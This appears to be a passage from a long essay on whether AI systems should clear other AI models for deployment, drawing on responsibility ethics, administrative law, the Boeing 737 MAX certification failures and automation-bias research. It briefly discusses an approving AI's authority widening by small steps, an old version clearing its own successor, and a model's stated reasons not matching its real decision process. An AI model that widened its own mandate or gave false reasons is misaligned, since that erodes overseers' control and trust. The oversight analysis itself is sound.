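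Making everyone involved answerable closes the responsibility gap, but it has drawbacks. Being answerable means having to explain and justify a decision, which is much less than being blamed for it. It also doesn't help an injured person much to learn that two hundred people owe her an answer. Kiener observes that we can't in practice hold everyone answerable, and that picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. He proposes that a suitably placed person take responsibility by declaring that she does so. Others may then turn to her for an answer without treating her unfairly.

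A signature on a clearance is a declaration of this kind, which is why the name matters and why signing seems to me more than a formality.

But a named human could answer for the approvals without deciding each case. The chair of the board could declare, on the day the AI system is installed, that she will answer for everything it approves.

The value of such a declaration depends on what the chair does next. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe how a person can answer for an AI agent without watching each of its actions. She first sets out the purposes, limits and considerations that should guide the agent, and when it must refer a case to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises her instructions. She remains answerable even if she did all this well and harm followed, because she had the opportunity to take precautions.

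On their account, responsibility for a false clearance depends on the circumstances. If the chair gave sound instructions and read the records carefully, she owes an explanation but may deserve no blame. If nobody had read the records for months, she is at fault. If the approving system failed to follow good instructions, its provider must answer for the failure. A developer that builds its own approving system is also the provider. Baum and colleagues also warn of "oversight theatre", in which people keep up the documents and inspections without controlling anything. A million machine-written justifications that no human can read would fail their standard. They think a system's deployment should wait until people can properly oversee it.

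This is the best reply to the demand that a human decide every case, but it was made for a different kind of work. Baum and colleagues' main example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour, so checking each message would defeat the purpose of having the secretary. A developer that clears 50 models a year makes about one approval decision a week. Baum and colleagues also leave aside cases with several agents and several people in charge, and an AI system judging another AI system is at least close to such a case.

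If the parents of an injured child ask why the company released this model, an officer who decided the case can give her own reasons for releasing it. The chair can say why she trusted the system and can read out the system's reasons, but she never weighed them. Kiener distinguishes a person who answers for her conduct from an eyewitness who gives a detached report, and on the particular release the chair is nearer to the eyewitness. How much this matters is disputable, since someone who mainly wants compensation and a safer procedure may not mind.

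Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that we should sometimes welcome them. Some choices are tragic, meaning that whoever makes them must sacrifice one serious obligation to another, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. People who make such choices suffer for it, and others often blame them unfairly. Delegating the choice to a machine could spare them the suffering and the blame. Danaher also replies to Di Nucci that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when making the choice oneself would not have been.

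Danaher's argument for delegating tragic choices to reliable machines fits a triage ward better than a product launch. A borderline release may be tragic too, since holding back a useful model can also lead to deaths. But a triage doctor did not create the shortage and has to choose, while a developer built the model, expects to profit from it, and can usually wait while it gathers more evidence. Sparing its executives the burden of the decision would remove one of the few things that make them hesitate. Danaher also grants that people who delegate too readily may lose the habit of moral judgement.

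### The nearest human

A named signatory can also be a convenient person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a "moral crumple zone" as a situation in which a human with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

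One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot could no longer work and control passed to the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up, which stalled the plane. The angle then became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot began to correct the error, the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on other aircraft.

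Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so a failed handover can only count as the pilot's fault.

A safety officer could end up in the same position. Suppose that an hour before launch, the approving system sends her a test record of several thousand pages and recommends release. She cannot check it in time and has no grounds to refuse, so she signs. If the model later causes harm, she could be blamed because she signed the release and the approving system worked as specified. Elish mentions a small precedent from 2015, when Tesla proposed that drivers "sign off" on each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal. The click transfers responsibility to the driver but adds very little judgement to the decision.

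Removing the signatory would not necessarily prevent scapegoating. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the software had misidentified her and that Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking, yet the safety driver, who may have been watching a programme on her phone, was the one who faced possible criminal charges. Under full automation, the blame for a false clearance might fall on the engineer on call or the employee who compiled the test record, neither of whom would have agreed to answer for the release.

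Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they don't show how common it is. She grants that the operators made real errors and that automation has made flying safer. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine of the 1980s, whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses. The blame went to the manufacturer, partly because months of inquiry came before the publicity and partly because the technicians had no way to see the fault. Still, her argument implies that any named officer needs at least the information and time to reach her own view, and the power to refuse. Without these, the officer is not the suitably placed person Kiener has in mind, and requiring her signature is less fair than requiring no signature at all.

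### Standing to object

Most of the people a dangerous model could harm are not the developer's customers, and nobody has asked for their consent. They have an interest both in the quality of the deployment decision and in being able to contest it. To contest it, they need to know who accepted the risk and have some prospect of getting that person overruled or replaced.

Baum and colleagues come close to this argument when they discuss who may challenge an AI agent's conduct. They write that people need readable records, but also a recognised right to object and the resources to use it. They add that reasonable people, thinking carefully and in good faith, would write different instructions for the same agent, so the instructions must be open to challenge. Reasonable people would also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and no measurement can settle that, so this judgment must be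 open to challenge too. Forethought's case for judging a decision method by its results runs into the same difficulty.

Sceptics can fairly object that the public has no such power now. It did not elect the chief executives of Anthropic or OpenAI and can't remove them, and Google does not say who sits in the forum that clears its models. A human signature is therefore not enough to make a decision legitimate, but it does give critics, regulators and courts a person to start with. A board can also replace an AI system that approves models, but anyone who wanted it to do so would first have to persuade its human directors.

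Legitimacy therefore depends on whether those people ever made the choice the public objects to. Take the invented candidate system with a tiny yearly chance of contributing to a disaster. If the board had written a rule permitting a risk of that size, opponents could attack the rule and the directors who voted for it. If the board had instead told the approving system to use its judgement, the system might clear the model because the average toll is low, and no human would ever have taken the view that opponents want to dispute. Since developers' current rules leave a great deal to judgement, the argument from legitimacy counts heavily against full automation today. It would weaken if developers wrote down what they are willing to accept and let outsiders challenge it.

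### Taking the power back

A board can formally switch off an AI system that approves releases at any time, but this might be much harder after five years of use. The officers who used to weigh releases would have left or lost practice; Elish reports that operators' skills fade when automation takes over. The company would have planned its launches around overnight clearance, and returning to human decisions would slow it down while its rivals carried on at the same pace. In 2004, when his examples of learning machines included lifts and a robot dog, Matthias already regarded giving up such machines as unrealistic.

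The system's authority could also grow without anyone deciding that it should. DeBardeleben notes that an AI system's powers can widen through steps that each look reasonable, while people become less able to see its work. A developer might first let the system approve minor updates, then models derived from ones that people had cleared, and then new models below a capability threshold. Eventually the developer would want to upgrade the approving system itself. If the old version cleared the new one, the board's original decision would now cover a system that no director had examined.

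No leading developer has handed its sign-off to an AI system, so this argument rests on analogy and may be overstated. Companies do take back powers they have delegated, and a board could prepare to do so. It could keep for itself every decision about the approving system's successor. It could have people decide one release in five without seeing the system's verdict, which at 50 releases a year would give them ten cases to keep them in practice. It could also let the system's authority expire each year unless the directors vote to renew it. The expiry date would probably help most, because if the directors were distracted or divided, the power would return to people without anyone having to win the argument for taking it back.

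## The case for limited delegation, with lessons from public agencies and aircraft certification

A board stops short of full automation if it lets an approving system's authority expire each year and makes every decision about the system's successor itself. Limited delegation generalizes these precautions. People set the standard, an AI system decides the cases that fall under it, and people always make certain decisions themselves.

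Suppose a developer's board lets the approving system clear a new version of a model if the officers cleared an earlier version within the past year and the new version scores at most two points higher than its predecessor on every test of dangerous capability, has the same safeguards, and will go to the same kinds of customer. The officers decide everything else. They also decide on the first release of each new generation of models and on any use of a model to build its successors, whatever the scores. Meta similarly sorts changes to its code into tiers.

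The rule would address the objection about legitimacy, because the directors have voted for a risk limit that opponents can dispute. It would also give the officers more time for the releases that need it. But the rule works only if someone notices when a case falls outside it, and the people who know most about a new model are usually the ones who built it and want to release it.

### What administrative law would demand

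Legislatures have long delegated decisions to bodies that know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for lessons in American administrative law, which governs public agencies. Congress often creates an agency because Congress itself lacks expertise, which also makes it hard for Congress to judge the agency's decisions. The agency may also drift from its purpose because of internal pressures or capture by the industry it regulates. A board that used an AI system to approve other AI systems would face both problems.

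Under the first doctrine, Congress may delegate power to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide how the agency uses it. An instruction to clear every model that is safe enough would fail this test, because it leaves the approving system to decide how much risk the public should bear. The invented rule above would probably pass, but most of the developers' current standards would not. A company that wanted to delegate today would first have to write down what its officers now decide by judgement.

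American courts used to defer to an agency's reading of the statute that created it, until the Supreme Court held in 2024 that this gave agencies too much autonomy. By the same reasoning, an AI system that approves others should not decide the limits of its own authority. If it is unclear whether a model is a new version or a new generation, a person should decide.

Under the major questions doctrine, Congress must be extremely explicit if it wants to let an agency decide a question of great significance. Caputo suggests that critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI might belong in this category, with humans either designing the rules themselves or closely instructing and overseeing an AI system that designs them. Applied to deployment approvals, the doctrine means that an AI system needs explicit authority to make decisions of this significance. A system that had approved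 office assistants for two years would not gain authority over a model that can plan biology experiments merely because nobody had thought to exclude it.

Judges often cannot tell whether an agency got the science right, but they can check whether it considered the whole record and gave reasons. Lawyers call the demanding version of this "hard look" review. The agency must give its actual reasons, not a justification invented afterwards. An AI system that approves other systems would therefore have to write down its reasons before a clearance took effect and address the evidence against release. A reviewer who could not have judged the model herself could still notice that testers reported four jailbreaks and the system addressed only three.

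Establishing that the stated reasons are the true ones is harder, because a model's explanation may not describe what produced its decision. Caputo hopes that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and monitoring of its chain of thought could eventually give more assurance than courts get from human agencies. Caputo may be right, but this depends on unfinished research and on models continuing to reason in a form that people can read.

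Hard look review also requires a reviewer who can set the decision aside. A court can send a decision back to an agency if it finds the agency's reasoning inadequate. When METR found fault with the Claude Opus 4.6 Risk Report, however, it could only publish its opinion.

The last doctrine is public participation. An agency that proposes a rule must notify the people the rule would affect and let them comment. Caputo thinks AI systems that make governance decisions should also have to consider and answer human input. Public comment on every release would be slow and might reveal dangerous details, but a developer could publish its draft standard for comment. Outsiders sometimes know things the drafters don't. Hospital staff, for example, might explain that an attack on an appointment system would do far more harm than the developer's testers had assumed. Software could process and answer a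 hundred thousand comments, but anyone who wants a different standard still has to reach a person with the power to change it.

Caputo does not discuss clearing individual models. His nearest example is the threshold at which a developer must comprehensively evaluate a system's risks. He would let an AI system research and propose that threshold, under clear guidance, while the decision to accept it "might still need to rest with an accountable human". In the invented rule, by contrast, people write the standard and software applies it. A developer could have AI propose the standard and also apply it, but then an officer who accepted a threshold she could not check would have contributed very little of the human judgement that is supposed to justify the delegation.

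He calls the analysis preliminary and concedes that administrative law is imperfect, that its rules are often vague, and that much of it does not fit AI. The paper is best read as a list of requirements for a serious delegation scheme. It contains no evidence that a scheme that met them would be safe.

### A system that may block but not clear

A more cautious developer could let the AI system block a deployment but still require a human to clear any model in which the system finds nothing wrong. A mistaken block usually only causes delay, whereas a false clearance may lead to deaths. The AI system also accepts no risk on anyone's behalf when it blocks a deployment, so most of the arguments for requiring a named human do not apply. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has this kind of power, since it can delay a release that the company's leadership has approved.

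Some invented figures illustrate what the rule would achieve. A developer considers 50 models a year, of which 5 should be held back. Its human panel misses one bad model in five, so it wrongly clears one a year. An AI system then examines every model the panel has cleared. If the system catches 80% of the bad models the panel missed, only one gets through every five years. But the panel and the system read the same test record, so they may well miss the same faults. If the system catches only 40% of the bad models the panel missed, three still get through every five years.

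The rule also adds delay. If the system wrongly blocks one in ten of the 45 sound models, it causes 4.5 false alarms a year. If each takes two weeks to resolve, the developer loses nine weeks of release time, spread over several products. There would be about six to eleven false alarms for each real one, because few bad models get past the panel.

Officers who have seen that many false alarms will be tempted to overrule the next block. If they may do so, the block is in effect a warning, and its usefulness depends heavily on whether they must record who overruled it and why, as Sharma proposes for any pause. If nobody may overrule it, the software can stop any release. That can be dangerous too, for instance when the blocked version would have fixed a security flaw in the version customers are using.

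A less obvious cost is that people may come to treat the absence of a block as approval. Let *h* be the share of bad models that the panel misses when it works alone, and *m* the share of those that the AI system misses as well. The two checks together let through a share *h* × *m*. Now suppose that the panel relaxes because it knows a second check will follow, and its own miss rate rises to *h*′. The developer is worse off than it was without the AI system if

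*h*′ × *m* > *h*, or equivalently *h*′ > *h*/*m*.

With *h* at 20% and *m* at 60%, the benefit disappears once the panel misses one bad model in three. If carelessness raises the panel's miss rate from one in five to two in five, the extra misses outweigh the benefit. If the system catches 80% of what the panel misses, *m* is 20% and *h*/*m* is 1, so carelessness could never outweigh the benefit. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because a careless panel would also miss obvious cases that the system would probably catch. Still, the rule is clearly safe only where the system finds faults that people tend to miss.

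The rule saves no human time, since a person still has to clear every model, so it loses much of the appeal of delegation. It seems best suited to the decisions that people have reserved for themselves. A developer that wants to move faster on small updates would have to let the system clear models too, and would then need some reason to think it could supervise a delegate that knows more than the developer does.

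### How manufacturers' staff certify aircraft

Aviation has a long record of this kind of delegation, and people who want governments to test AI models often cite it. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021) distinguishes three approvals that an American airliner needs before it carries passengers. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate allows the manufacturer to build it, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that each finished aircraft conforms to the approved design and meets safety standards.

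The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is responsible for these approvals but does not do all the work. The law allows it to delegate tasks to qualified people outside the agency, and it has done so for more than fifty years. Under the present programme, which dates from 2005, a manufacturer maintains a unit of its own employees who check designs and tests on the FAA's behalf. The company pays them, but they are supposed to represent the regulator on these tasks. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to an official audit quoted in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

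The FAA's system was meant to work much like limited delegation for AI. Delegates would handle familiar, low-risk designs, and the agency would keep what was new or critical to safety. For a long time the results looked excellent. Between 2010 and 2018, American airlines had one passenger death in roughly ninety million flights.

### What investigators found about the 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered flight control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and most pilots did not know the software existed.

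The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before certification, Boeing held 79 of 91. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) records that the FAA at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS and later delegated them. The review panel, which included NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, believed that the FAA's involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

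Boeing also influenced whether MCAS appeared to need close scrutiny. In 2013 its employees planned to describe the software as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's delegates agreed to the plan. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the software versions that included the low-speed function.

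Some of the delegates knew of serious problems. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four delegates knew about the test, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Delegates who kept quiet about such problems did not always break a rule, because they had no general duty to pass on what they knew.

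In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Delegates were supposed to try to resolve concerns within Boeing before taking them to the FAA's experts. The FAA was poorly placed to discover these concerns itself, because the office overseeing the roughly 1,500 people in Boeing's delegated organisation had 45 staff, including 24 engineers.

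Democratic staff wrote the House report in severe language, but other investigators reached similar conclusions. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had still seriously misunderstood MCAS and the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that delegates were independent. Review by the regulator's own staff was not always a safeguard either, as the House committee describes cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts and sided with Boeing.

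Even so, the international panel wrote that, with adequate oversight, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety". That sounds right, but adequate oversight is hard to provide. It requires experts, and agencies tend to delegate because they have too few of them.

### The reform and Boeing's regained authority

In December 2020, Congress repealed its 2018 instruction that the FAA make full use of delegation. According to Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification*, the new law also prohibits the FAA from delegating the approval of key safety design features, while allowing delegation on less critical matters. This resembles the major questions doctrine in restricting delegation of the most important decisions.

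Under the U.S. Code, the FAA must approve each new delegate individually and may not let the company do so. Candidates must be technically proficient and of good moral character. The FAA can withdraw its approval at any time for any reason it considers appropriate, though it must give notice and allow an appeal within the agency. A supervisor at a manufacturer of large aircraft who interferes with a delegate's work faces a civil penalty.

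Other changes are meant to get more information to the FAA. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* describes a policy that lets delegates speak freely with the agency's certification staff at any time. A manufacturer that wants to change an approved design must also disclose at the start, in a single document, every new system and every planned change to an existing system that it knows about. That requirement would have made it harder to present MCAS as a minor addition.

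Meanwhile, the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. From 29 September 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing certify some aircraft again, with the company and the agency issuing certificates in alternating weeks. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported comparable quality findings in both sets of weeks and restored Boeing's authority for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026.

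An AI developer could copy this trial by assigning routine updates alternately to its officers and to the approving system, then having a third party look for faults in both groups. But the FAA's announcement contains no figures, and the trial tested a narrow skill. Airways points out that Boeing regained the power to certify individual aircraft, not its own type designs. Checking that a finished aircraft matches an approved design is like clearing a small update. MCAS was a fault in the design itself, so alternating who issued airworthiness certificates each week would not have revealed it.

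### What carries over to AI

The most direct parallel is that the delegate holds the information. Boeing's engineers knew what MCAS could do, while the FAA received descriptions scattered across several documents. An approving system would read the test record, while the directors would see only whatever summary reached them. A developer might also describe a large change as a small one to keep it within the system's mandate, as Boeing preferred to call MCAS an addition.

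The developer would instead exert pressure through the approving system's training and instructions. A witness in a whistleblower report by the Senate Commerce Committee described having to test engines on the FAA's behalf while also being responsible for preparing them to pass. A developer that used one team to train both the candidate system and the approving system would create the same conflict.

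Loss of expertise may be the hardest problem to avoid, because an agency short of engineers delegates more, and its engineers then see less of the work and become less able to supervise it. The international panel found that some FAA engineers had limited knowledge of key parts of the 737 MAX, and that their lack of involvement may have left them without the insight to judge compliance. Safety officers who stopped examining small updates could come to know less about the models in the same way, and would then be less prepared to assess the flagship releases they still reviewed themselves.

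Unlike an approving AI system, the FAA's delegates were people, whom prosecutors could charge if they knowingly lied to the agency. This difference matters for lies, which the threat of prosecution deters, but not for silence, because the delegates who kept quiet broke no rule. A developer could deal with silence by also sending human reviewers every document the approving system receives, which would be more reliable than hoping that a worried employee will speak up.

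But human delegates can also dissent. In 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, the kind of failure that later brought down both aircraft. Boeing did not act on the question, but investigators could find a record of it, and a whistleblower gave Congress the survey about pressure. Copies of a single model would be less likely to include a dissenter.

Finally, the FAA is a public authority outside Boeing that can ground its aircraft. A developer that delegated clearances to its own software would have no such authority over it unless a government or another independent institution took on the role. In that respect, the usual proposal for AI is weaker than the arrangement that failed with the 737 MAX.

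### The conditions for delegation

The scope of the delegation has to be narrow and stay narrow. The hypothetical rule at the start of this section lets each update score two points higher than the last, so ten updates could add twenty points without any human decision. The international panel found a similar problem with the 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative of an aircraft certified in 1967. The procedure for approving changes handled single changes well but their cumulative effect poorly. The board should therefore measure every version against the last one that people cleared. Any extension of the mandate should need the same formal vote as the original delegation, so that it cannot grow task by task as Boeing's did.

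The reasons for a clearance must be written down before it takes effect, so that a reviewer can check them against the full test record. The reviewer needs direct access to that record because a developer's summary could leave out the equivalent of the ten-second test. She also needs the power to suspend the clearance while she asks questions.

Appeals against clearing an AI system for deployment are more valuable than appeals against blocking one, because the people a clearance endangers seldom know that anyone has made a decision. Most appeal systems serve applicants who have been refused, and a product team would certainly use one to contest a block. Safety staff, outside testers and customers should all be able to appeal a clearance. A person should decide each appeal afresh, because the approving system would probably repeat whatever error had prompted it.

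Boeing's authorisation now runs for three years. An approving system's authority should expire sooner, since three years spans several generations of AI models. It should also end whenever the developer changes the system or its instructions, because one version's good decisions are only weak evidence about the next. At each renewal, the directors could ask how many clearances people had reversed and whether the officers could still do the work themselves.

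A delegator can recover an authority it has given away, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. It took back from Boeing the power to issue the aircraft's airworthiness certificates and used it for about six years. But it acted only after the crashes, and it could act because it still had inspectors who knew how to examine an aircraft. A developer that delegated approvals to AI systems would have to keep enough experienced officers to take over every clearance at short notice, even in years when they had little to do.

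A developer would also have to decide what happens to models its approving system has already cleared if it loses confidence in that system. Under American law, the FAA may let a new delegate start work for up to thirty days while it considers the application. If it then rejects the candidate, it must review every decision that person made in the meantime. On the same principle, the developer would have to re-examine every model the system had cleared that was still in use. If the system had approved 40 updates a year for two years, the developer's officers might have up to 80 models to review while customers were still using them.

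## Whether a human signature still checks anything

The three positions diverge over what happens when an officer is asked to sign off on the approving system's recommendation. The case for requiring her signature assumes that she might refuse. If in practice she never would, her signature delays deployment and gives the company someone to blame, but doesn't protect the public. Elish calls a person who takes the blame in this way a "moral crumple zone." Researchers have studied whether people really examine a machine's recommendations for about thirty years.

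### Why people follow a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated aid and give too little weight to other information, even when that information contradicts the aid. People miss problems because the aid did not flag them (errors of omission) and follow bad advice that they could have checked (errors of commission). An officer who signs a false clearance usually makes both errors, because the approving system has missed a fault and also recommends release.

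*Automation*, a 1990s report for NASA by the psychologist Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. Half had an aid that announced events they needed to respond to, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though the experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the on-screen gauges were always right. Students with the aid still did better overall, handling about 89 events correctly, compared with 84 for the others.

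In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried to reduce errors by adding a second crew member, ordering some participants to verify every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" beside the instructions. None of these worked. Explaining automation bias to the students beforehand cut errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on errors of omission. That is discouraging for sign-offs, where the dangerous case is a fault that the system doesn't report. However, the students were also busy steering with a joystick, while a safety officer can review the evidence without another task competing for her attention.

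Professionals follow wrong AI suggestions too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

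*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on work like their own. A safety officer would therefore probably do better than Skitka's students, but the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work, and most of them still followed bad advice.

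### What people add to an AI's decision

A reviewer who defers too often might still catch enough errors to be worth having. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger on tasks that, like a sign-off, required a choice among fixed options (*g* = −0.27).

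The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse (−0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same interface for different tasks, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People were right 55% of the time on the reviews, and the two together 69%. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement.

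An approving system that judges as well as the best human panel falls between these two results. But usually one officer signs, not the panel, and if she judges less well than the system, these findings predict that letting her overrule it would make decisions worse on average. The experiments run only to June 2023, and most were done in laboratories. Average accuracy is also a poor way to judge a sign-off, because wrongly approving a system can do far more harm than wrongly delaying one.

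Newer trials with stronger models have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) in which doctors received an AI system's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both groups diagnosed better than doctors using conventional resources, but neither group clearly outperformed the AI alone.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined when doctors change their minds. In the study, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only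 8 of the 23 where a source seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the supporting sources were not assigned at random, so the wrong answers that came with them may simply have been more plausible. The result is still relevant because an approving system would also present its recommendation as an argument with references, in this case to the test record.

### Laws that require a human, and 300,000 signatures

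Governments often require a human decision without asking whether people can provide the check. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green argues that the first group invites rubber-stamping, because any nominal human step satisfies the wording. He thinks discretion often fails too. American judges, for example, often override risk scores, but mostly to detain people the tool recommended releasing.

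Green concludes that policies requiring human oversight create a false sense of security and help organisations adopt tools they could not otherwise justify. His evidence is less uniform than this suggests, since he also cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's errors.

American health insurance shows that a required signature can involve almost no review. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, which compared each diagnosis with a list of accepted tests and treatments and marked the mismatches. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on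 each. One doctor rejected about 60,000 claims in a month, and a former colleague said it took ten seconds "to do 50 at a time".

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to speed up payment. But internal records show that its doctors received monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had handled, and that the company expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient who did appeal was a physician. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial of coverage for his $350 blood test, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

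State insurance regulators began searching their complaint records, ProPublica later reported, and patients sued. Patients won about 80% of their appeals against denials, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), though people who appeal probably have better cases than those who do not. According to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025), California then passed a law, in force since January 2025, that forbids insurers to deny coverage on the sole basis of an AI algorithm, and "sole" is the kind of wording Green distrusts.

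A court has been willing to look beyond a doctor's formal sign-off. Cigna argued that it had met its health plans' requirement for a medical director's decision because its doctors were the ones using the system. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the whole case and rejected a reading under which an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The court has not decided who is right, and *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which the two sides filed in August, gives a trial date of November 2027.

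No AI developer releases models so often that its officers would have to sign every 1.2 seconds. But the pressure at Cigna came from the company as well as from the number of claims. Cigna could have hired more doctors, but the executive who designed PxDx told ProPublica that this would add administrative expense. A developer in a hurry would also have to choose between hiring more reviewers and rushing the ones it has.

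### What a reviewer adds

The value of a human review depends on its quality. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that 1,000 candidate systems come up for clearance and 20 are unsafe. The approving system blocks 18 of the unsafe ones, wrongly clears 2 and, for simplicity, clears all 980 safe ones. A human officer then reviews the 982 cleared systems. She prevents an average of 0.1 unsafe deployments if she catches 5% of the approving system's misses, and 1 if she catches 50%.

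A developer that considers 50 models a year takes 20 years to reach 1,000. At that rate, the careless officer prevents one bad deployment every 200 years, and the careful officer prevents one every 20 years. If a careful review takes a week, 982 of them occupy one officer roughly full time for those 20 years. That time is well spent if the model she stops could have contributed to thousands of deaths, but hard to defend if it would have given customers bad travel advice. This is a reason to reserve human review for the most dangerous models, as limited delegation does.

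They also change if the officer may release models that the system has blocked. Let *c* be the share of the system's misses that she catches and *r* the share of its correct blocks that she overturns. The number of bad deployments she prevents, on balance, is

2*c* − 18*r*.

With *c* at 50%, the officer does more harm than good once *r* exceeds one in 18. If she catches half the system's misses but gives in to the product team on two of the 18 blocked models, the public is worse off than under full automation. A person can make a good system worse in this way, as in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. A developer that trusts its approving system this much should let the officer block models the system approved, but make it much harder for her to approve models it blocked.

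The two officers' records would be hard to tell apart. At 50 models a year, the system wrongly clears one about every ten years, so either officer could sign for a decade without seeing a model that should have been rejected. She would learn from experience that the recommendation is always right, which is how Dratsch and colleagues built up the radiologists' trust.

### From 5% to 50%

Time probably matters most, because people check less when checking takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewing an AI system's suggested annotations were less likely to correct a wrong one when correcting it took extra effort. Most sign-off procedures would have the same flaw, since an officer can agree just by signing but has to write a memo and defend it in a meeting to refuse. Agreeing would no longer be the easy option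 under two rules that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends: requiring a written reason for agreement as well as for disagreement, and auditing a sample of the agreements.

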